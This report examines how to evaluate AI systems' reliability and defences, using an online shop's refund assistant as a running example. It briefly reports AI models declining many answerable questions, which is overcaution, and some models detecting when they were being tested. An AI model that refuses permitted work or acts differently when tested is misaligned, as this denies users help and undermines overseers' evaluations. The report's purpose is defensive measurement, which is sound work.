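Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use these figures to work out what each model did over the whole test. We calculated the wrong and "neither" columns in the table, as well as Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.2's guessing rate.

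| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither (partly correct or declined) | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it has the highest net score because it answers so many others correctly. Opus 5.5 guesses on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it gives more wrong answers overall because there are more of those questions.

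The guessing rate can also rise when a system improves, because its denominator excludes correct answers. Out of 100 questions, Argon answers about 48 correctly and two wrongly, and the other 50 are partly correct or declined. If it learnt the answers to 40 of those 50, it would still give only two wrong answers, but its guessing rate would rise from 4% (2 ÷ 52) to 17% (2 ÷ 12).

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. With a four-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores about 31 and both Gemini models score 40. Carbon overtakes Fable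 5.2 once the penalty reaches about three points. A shop that has to honour whatever its assistant promises might well prefer Carbon, while a student who checks every answer would probably choose Fable 5.2.

Guessing rates can change quickly between models. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates also depend on a model's settings, so they are incomplete if reported without them. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, for example, is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort.

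*KGHaluBench* (2026) defines the hallucination rate differently, as a share of all answers, including correct ones. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave satisfactory answers to 38.8% of the benchmark's questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. Excluding correct answers from the denominator would raise the rates to about 49% and 96%.

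A low guessing rate can also hide excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, which suggests that this could severely limit their usefulness. *Know2Guess* (2026) addresses the problem by separating questions a model should answer from those it should decline. Qwen3-8B, a small model, declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small model, declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of those it should have answered.

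AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without looking anything up, so its rates don't show how often the shop's assistant would make up a delivery date when it can read the order records. The shop could measure that by asking for details that are missing from some records and counting how often the assistant supplies them anyway. It should mix in questions about orders with complete records, to check that the assistant still answers when it can. Artificial Analysis asks each of its 3,000 questions only once, but the shop should ask each of its own more than once, because an assistant that says it doesn't know on one run may guess on the next.

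## What changes when a person uses the system

A person who asks a language model for help has to describe the problem, understand the answer and decide whether to act on it. A customer of the online shop might forget to mention that a coat was a gift, misread the assistant's reply about exchanges, or disbelieve a correct reply and keep a coat that doesn't fit. A test that gives the model a complete question and marks its answer doesn't detect these mistakes, so a model's score can be much higher than its users' success rate.

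### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Three groups consulted a language model released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

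Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to 48%.

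The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, so the failure often began before the model replied. At best, participants included about half of the relevant suggestions in their final answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. Sixteen began with a message that left out necessary facts, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions little better than at random.

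The models made mistakes too. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a type of brain haemorrhage. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in identifying relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would have had more chances to be right.

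Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. These might ask better questions, but they would still depend on what the user tells them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports how well six leading models chose a level of care in tests without human users. When the models answered in free text, they were 85% accurate on cases with objective data and 73% on cases with only symptoms. The symptom-only cases may simply be harder, but symptoms are often all a person at home can supply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical benchmarks for using ready-made cases, which skip the stage where patients decide what to mention.

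### Studies in which users gained

People have done better with a language model in several other studies, including some in medicine.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose three written cases with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use books and websites. Students with GPT-4o took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the others.

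*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 66 students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Some had an assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the case files, and they were 26% faster than those without it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. No group reconsidered its answers without the assistant, so a second look may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

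*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers that 667 people gave to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models.

| Study | Model and year of release | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues (naming a condition) | Three models, 2024 | up to 48% | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
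| Roemer and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| Worledge and colleagues | GPT-4.1, 2025 | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, 2025 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Riedl and Weidmann | GPT-4o, 2024 | 55.5% | 71% | 24 points above people alone |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 55.5% | 39% | 16 points above people alone |

The law figures are averages over the seven requirements. The 87.5% for the dermatology assistant covers only the 192 questions that three physicians each rated.

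The students and physicians had less trouble describing the problem than the members of the public. Roemer and colleagues told students to enter the complete case and made them try again if they left anything out. The legal assistant read the case files itself, and the dermatology assistant received the same written questions as the physicians. These users also had professional training, which probably helped them judge the answers, so the studies don't show whether the training or the easier description mattered more.

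Researchers disagree about whether people add anything to a strong model. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) considers the two models they studied and concludes that GPT-4o alone beats the team. It argues that the result depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two, so a more capable AI can make a team less accurate.

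Other results favour human-AI teams. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone answered just over a third correctly. Picking the best of a team's AI systems for each question would have got about three-quarters right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and AI were about equally accurate on 122 low-confidence test items, and each of three ways of combining the two did better than either alone.

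### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose two assistants each tell 100 of the shop's customers whether they can return an item, and each assistant is right 80 times. Assistant A quotes the rule it applied, while assistant B only answers yes or no. Customers who reject the advice assume the opposite. The table shows how many customers rely appropriately on each assistant.

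| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Assistant A leaves 92 customers with the right answer (76 + 16), and assistant B leaves 68 (64 + 4). Both groups accepted advice 80 times, so they were equally trusting overall. But B's customers accepted 80% of the advice whether it was right or wrong, and would have done better to accept all of it. For yes-or-no questions, if a is the assistant's accuracy:

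- User's accuracy = a × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

With more than two possible answers, a user can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer.

Chanda and colleagues used a stricter measure that counts only cases where the advice could change the outcome. When physicians were wrong at first and the assistant was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right at first and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

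Citations made physicians more willing to follow the assistant, whether it was right or wrong:

| | Physician thought a citation supported the answer | Physician saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians judged the citations themselves, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it. The figures therefore don't prove that the citations changed their minds. Still, the rule assistant A quoted would protect customers only if they could tell when it didn't apply.

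A good average can also hide harm in particular cases. In one of Roemer and colleagues' three cases, GPT-4o usually mistook a young woman's rheumatoid arthritis for a childhood form of arthritis. Of the 34 students with access to the model, 25 had the right diagnosis before consulting it and 18 afterwards. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the childhood disease and kept their correct answer.

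Being able to ask such questions may matter. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. On every item the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that conversation helps, though the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

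### What users say they mind

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025, and classifiers built on Claude sorted the answers. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), which covered false statements, fake citations and the work of checking answers. One Brazilian employee said, "I had to take photos to convince the AI it was wrong". The next most common concerns were jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Some users also worried that AI is too restricted (11.7%), which includes wrongful refusals.

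Across the whole interview, 37% of people mentioned unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had encountered it themselves. Only 22% mentioned AI as an aid to decisions.

The survey does not rank everyday failures. The interviewer asked first about hopes, then whether AI could develop in ways that would conflict with the person's hopes or values, which invites worries about the future. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so anyone who had given up on AI because of its mistakes was probably missing. Anthropic has also surveyed 52,000 Americans, and describes that survey as covering Americans generally. But no survey can count the errors that users never notice, such as a wrong loyalty balance.

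Researchers can also survey people about what they do with the answers they get. Of the 297 respondents in Yun and Bickmore's *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), 63 used chatbots for health information. About a fifth of the 63 checked the information elsewhere, and about half followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines. The sample is small, and respondents may misremember what they did.

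### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Many researchers, including Banerjee and colleagues and Ng and colleagues, use a language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

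Customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to help than real people. They supplied names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also less likely to accuse the agent of anything. The table compares messages from both groups.

| Share of messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
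| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also rate the service differently from people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to report that the agent had completed the task. People's judgements differed even more from the benchmark's automatic check. They rated 71% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from faults in the benchmark, and some may arise because customers can't see the records. The participants were playing a role, so real customers with money at stake might behave differently.

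The choice of user simulator can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks on which the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to tasks on which it had always succeeded. Success with simulated customers therefore averaged 50%, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty, and they went in both directions. With these participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations. Each task had only five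 simulated runs, so chance probably explains part of the improvement on the hardest tasks, but it is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

Simulation can also hide worse service for some customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

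Simulated patients were similarly misleading in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the results.

Better simulators may be hard to build. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When they instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, the model's overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, because some behaviours improved while others got worse. They still recommend simulators for quick, broad comparisons of agents. People should then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and researchers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

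## Putting the measurements into one evaluation

Suppose the online shop has tested its assistant against cheats, on honest messages, over repeated runs and with volunteers. The owner must now use the resulting percentages to decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest making such decisions as engineers do for other machines. They argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and gives evidence.

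### Failure, conditions and evidence

The definition of failure should cover both the result and how the system reached it. An assistant that pays the right refund after reading another customer's records has failed, even if nobody complains. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the model's written reasoning is unsound. The shop would find this much harder to check than payments and permissions because, as they acknowledge, a model may write its reasoning to justify an answer it reached in some other way.

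They count it as a success when a system detects that it can't support an answer and passes the case to a person. The shop would have to limit this rule, since an assistant that passed every case to staff would never fail. The shop could count a handover as a failure if the assistant had everything it needed to settle the case.

The operating conditions include the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the system relies on and the attacks it may face. If the shop's results covered only customers who write in English about refunds of up to £20, they would not show how well the system handles customers who write in French or want a refund on a £2,000 laptop.

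The evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its instructions change. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change and retesting whatever it affects, but with a language model it is hard to know what a change will affect. A new instruction to sound friendlier might also make the assistant more willing to grant refunds. The shop could rerun a fixed set of attacks and ordinary requests after every change, and repeat the whole evaluation when it switches to a new model. It should also rerun the fixed set on a schedule, in case the model's developer makes an unannounced change.

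Testers should be careful when combining results for separate parts of a system. Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks and the model, tested alone, fails on 10%. If these failures are independent, 2% of attacks will get past both. But if the filter misses every attack that works on the model, 10% will. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying such rates without evidence of independence.

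*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests models, describes a method for combining separate results. It gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The imaginary developer in the example tests the safeguards one at a time because testing them all together is often impractical. The shop's system is small enough to test as a whole. A larger developer could at least run a sample of attacks against the complete system to check the combined estimate.

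### Why incident counts need a denominator

A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show this with self-driving cars, since comparable field records for language-model agents are still missing. Companies testing these cars on public roads in California report the miles driven and each disengagement, or exit from autonomous mode. The table covers December 2017 to November 2019. We calculated the approximate mileages from the other two columns.

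| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times Waymo's. Even the rates count only disengagements. A disengagement doesn't mean the car crashed, and a car that did something dangerous without anyone taking over would not appear in the figures.

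The shop could make the same mistake with its own records. If it found 12 undue refunds in October and 18 in November, the assistant would seem to have got worse. But if the number of conversations rose from 40,000 to 90,000, the rate of undue refunds fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per 1,000 conversations.

The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the system. A filter judges each request separately, so failures per request is a suitable measure. For an agent, failures per task or per hour of work is usually better. An agent that took twice as many steps to do the same work, with the same number of failures, would halve its failure rate per step without serving anyone better.

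Public registries of agent incidents usually lack a denominator. Pan and colleagues consider them useful for studying causes but not for estimating how often agents fail.

### What the report should contain

The table lists what a report on a defence should contain and why, with invented entries for the shop.

| Contents | Reason | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Results apply only to the version tested | Model, instructions, tools and filter in service on 1 November |
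| Users and attackers assumed | A defence may suit one group and fail another | Customers writing in English; cheats with one account and ten messages |
| Results under adaptive attack | Fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong | 30 testers sent ten messages each; none got an undue refund |
| Harm to legitimate use | A defence can stop attacks by blocking everyone | The filter blocked 5 of 10,000 honest messages |
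| Repeated-run reliability | A single success may be luck | 188 of 200 requests succeeded in all five runs |
| Results with people | Users leave out facts and misread answers | 51 of 60 volunteers got the right outcome |
| Severity of failures | A late reply matters less than a leaked address | Of the 12 requests that failed, 11 caused delays and one a double refund |
| Cost | A defence may cost more than it saves | 0.2 seconds per reply; three minutes of staff time per blocked message |
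| Uncertainty | Small tests leave wide margins of error | Up to 9.5% of similar cheats might succeed |
| Monitoring after release | Customers, attackers and software change | Undue refunds per 1,000 conversations, reviewed weekly |

The shop should also report the security and service results with the filter switched off, to show what the filter contributes. It shouldn't combine the entries into one score, because an average could make an ineffective filter look adequate.

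### Choosing between two filters

The owner still needs a way to weigh missed attacks against blocked customers. Filter A, from the earlier base-rate calculation, catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. Filter B catches 80% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests. Both screen the same million requests, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Difference |
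|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | 500 | 9,499 |

B misses 15 more attacks than A but raises about 9,499 fewer false alarms. A is therefore better only if a missed attack is worse than about 633 false alarms (9,499 ÷ 15).

If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, B would miss 1,500 more attacks than A but raise 9,405 fewer false alarms. The threshold would fall to about 6.3, even though neither filter had changed.

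In general, let p, TPR and FPR be the base rate, catch rate and false positive rate, as before, and let h be the harm from one missed attack divided by the harm from one false alarm. When A catches more attacks than B but also raises more false alarms, A is better if:

- h > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (FPR of A − FPR of B) ÷ (TPR of A − TPR of B)

In the first example, this is 9,999 × 0.0095 ÷ 0.15, or about 633.

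The same formula can compare each filter with having none, which catches nothing and blocks nobody. With 100 attacks, B is better than no filter once h exceeds about 6.2, and A is once h exceeds about 105. So the shop should use no filter if h is below about 6.2, B if it is between about 6.2 and 633, and A if it is higher. At h = 200, a seller could truthfully say that A is better than no filter, but B would be the better choice.

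With refunds capped at £20, a missed attack costs the shop at most £20. If staff cost £15 an hour and spend three minutes on each false alarm, a false alarm costs 75p. The ratio of these two costs, h, is then about 27, so the shop should choose B. If the assistant could refund £2,000 laptops, h would be about 2,700 and A would be better. If refunds stayed capped at £20 but each false alarm also lost the shop £5 in future sales, h would drop to about 3.5 and the shop would do better with no filter.

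These results depend on several estimates, including the catch rates, which should come from adaptive attacks. If A caught only 85% of those attacks and B still caught 80%, the threshold would rise from 633 to about 1,900. The base rate is hard to measure because the shop may never notice its most successful cheats, and a weak filter may attract more cheats.

### Why to report catastrophic harms separately

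Adding up harms works well when they are small and frequent. Pan and colleagues give a simple formula for risk:

- Risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

They point out that most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic. An average can hide this difference. Suppose the shop expects to lose £10,000 a year to 500 undue refunds of £20 each. It also faces a 1% chance each year of losing £1 million from a leak of all its customers' records. Both have an expected cost of £10,000 a year, but the shop can budget for the refunds, whereas the leak might bankrupt it.

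The estimate for the leak is also much less certain. If the true probability of a leak were 5%, the expected cost would be £50,000. Several years without a leak would hardly help the shop tell 1% from 5%, whereas a few months of records would give a good estimate of its losses from refunds.

With a single sum, saving thousands of customers a few seconds each could also appear to justify a slightly higher chance of a disastrous leak. The shop should therefore report the possible leak separately, with a range for its probability and the controls that limit it, such as giving the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records. Pan and colleagues similarly advise against combining car crashes with disengagements unless the analysis explicitly accounts for severity.

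### How much a test can establish

Suppose the assistant handles 300 independent requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when r is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n independent trials without a failure, the limit is:

- Highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

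A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Tests that do find failures also leave the true failure rate uncertain. The shop's filter wrongly blocked 5 of 10,000 honest messages, or 0.05%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.016% to 0.12%. Over a million honest messages, that is about 160 to 1,200 wrongful blocks.

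Small tests make the choice between the two filters just as uncertain. If testers measured each catch rate on a different set of 100 attacks, the true gap could be between 6 and 24 percentage points instead of 15, so the threshold of 633 false alarms could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,600. This uncertainty wouldn't affect the choice at an h of 27, which is far below that range, but it would at 800, which is inside it.

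All these limits assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If the 300 requests were really ten requests in thirty wordings each, and all the wordings of a request succeeded or failed together, the shop would have only ten independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate would be about 26%.

Adaptive attacks are not independent trials either, because the attacker uses each reply to choose the next attempt. It is better to treat each of the shop's 30 testers as one trial than to conclude from their 300 failed attempts that the success rate is below 1%. With no successes among 30 testers, up to 9.5% of similar testers might succeed within ten messages. This limit doesn't apply to more skilled attackers, who might succeed every time, and a larger sample of unskilled testers wouldn't reveal that.

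Failures in ordinary use can also cluster, for instance after a faulty update. In the California data, disengagements varied more from month to month than independent events would, so Pan and colleagues widened their margins of error. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but with the wider margin this could not be distinguished from no change. The monthly falls of 7% for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI were still clear. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's figures justified further monitoring but not a claim of progress.

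### Official guidance

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for planning evaluations, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In this method, tests called Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

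*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The shop would first identify the decision it needs to make, such as whether to let the assistant pay refunds. It would then design the tests, run them and work out what the results mean for that decision.

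The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, approves of this omission because organisations tend to turn such lists into paperwork. The draft also includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target.

Common tests are useful because buyers need to compare products. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the non-governmental research organisation GovAI notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends shared benchmarks, with false positive rates on harmless prompts and standard measures of how easily attackers can get past the safeguards. Developers can allow comparison and still test for a particular use by reporting a small common set of tests alongside others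 designed for that use. GovAI also recommends separate results for each major version of a deployment, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

The most direct official guidance on testing defences comes from AISI. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers of advanced models:

- State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
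- Describe the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the protection effective over time.
- Gather evidence, such as results from expert attackers and fixed tests, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
- Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

None of the five steps is about harm to legitimate users, so a developer could follow them all and still overlook too many wrongful refusals. Providing false positive rates, as GovAI requests, would help fill this gap.

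The example safety case links test results to decisions. Its developer estimates how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards would prevent. If the remaining risk rises above a limit set in advance, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment. The resulting risk estimate is more useful than an attack success rate alone, but it depends on assumptions about how easily attackers give up, which are much harder to test than the safeguards.

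Other official guidance covers only part of the problem. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union, is about automated tests of language models. It excludes tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents, and studies of how much AI improves people's performance, though it refers readers to other work on the last two. Its advice on automated marking still applies to defences. It recommends that evaluators check the marks against human judgements on a representative sample, and consider whether automation leads them to measure what is easy to mark instead of what matters.

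*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, acknowledges that automated tests can't meet every objective. According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement about statistical methods, common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating uplift, the improvement in what people can do with a system's help.

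Guidance on monitoring after release is at an earlier stage. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They explain that tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models have detected when they were being tested.

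Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how well it serves people, security, compliance with rules, and effects on society. They found repeated requests for more guidance, but few established practices or validated methods. The shop can therefore follow official advice to monitor its assistant, but it will have to choose most of the measures itself. Pan and colleagues suggest several that would suit it, including the number of serious actions the monitoring misses, the burden of false alarms, and the time it takes to detect and contain a failure.

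### Rewarding defence and reliability work

An evaluation with all these parts takes far more work than finding one successful attack. Zhang leaves open how to reward work on defences. The concrete proposals here come from neighbouring fields and concern replication, which has a similar problem because carefully repeating someone else's experiment is useful but seldom seems new.

One proposal is to give such work its own tracks at leading conferences. Researchers surveyed in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) suggested this for replications, along with workshops and requirements to share code and data. The paper concludes that the community already values replication, and that the difficulty is making it visible and professionally sustainable.

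A track for defence evaluations could ask reviewers to judge papers by how thoroughly they test a defence, even if the defence is old. It could accept a careful study showing that a well-known guardrail fails, or that it works but blocks too many customers. However, hiring committees might treat papers from the new track as second-class, and researchers would then still prefer to publish attacks in the main track.

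*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) proposes replacing the usual software engineering conference paper with a registered proposal and a results report. With registration, reviewers generally assess a study's question and method before the results are known. In research on defences, this would remove much of the incentive to test against weak attacks, because acceptance would no longer depend on the defence surviving.

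Researchers can't register every step of an adaptive attack in advance, because the attacker decides what to try next after seeing the first replies. They could instead register the attacker's knowledge, skills, time and number of attempts, and the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. They could also commit to reporting the false positive rate on a fixed set of legitimate requests.

According to the same paper, readers rely on reputation when there are no incentives for independent replication, and work by well-known groups rarely faces later criticism. In security, this could leave a famous defence untested. But in a survey the paper discusses, some software engineers thought reviewers already cared too much about thorough evaluation and too little about new ideas. A conference that demanded all ten entries from every defence paper could therefore worsen the imbalance between attack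 and defence research, because attack papers don't have to meet that standard.

Funders could pay for work that conferences are unlikely to reward, such as the benchmark maintenance that Zhang wants supported. Pan and colleagues call for partnerships in which companies share field data with academics, and for a repository that records failures along with the amount of use and the system version. Researchers could then calculate failure rates for agents, as they can for the Californian cars.

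Bug bounties already pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The AI Security Institute lists bounty platforms among the third parties that can gather evidence about safeguards. Bounties bring in adaptive attackers whom a developer might not otherwise find, but they don't pay anyone to measure wrongful refusals. A developer could offer a second bounty for legitimate requests that its defence blocks, which would give outsiders a reason to look for both kinds of error.

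Conferences could test some of these ideas with little effort. They could publish how many attack, defence and user-side papers they received and accepted before and after introducing a new track. Researchers could then see whether the track changed what people submitted, what reviewers accepted, or neither.
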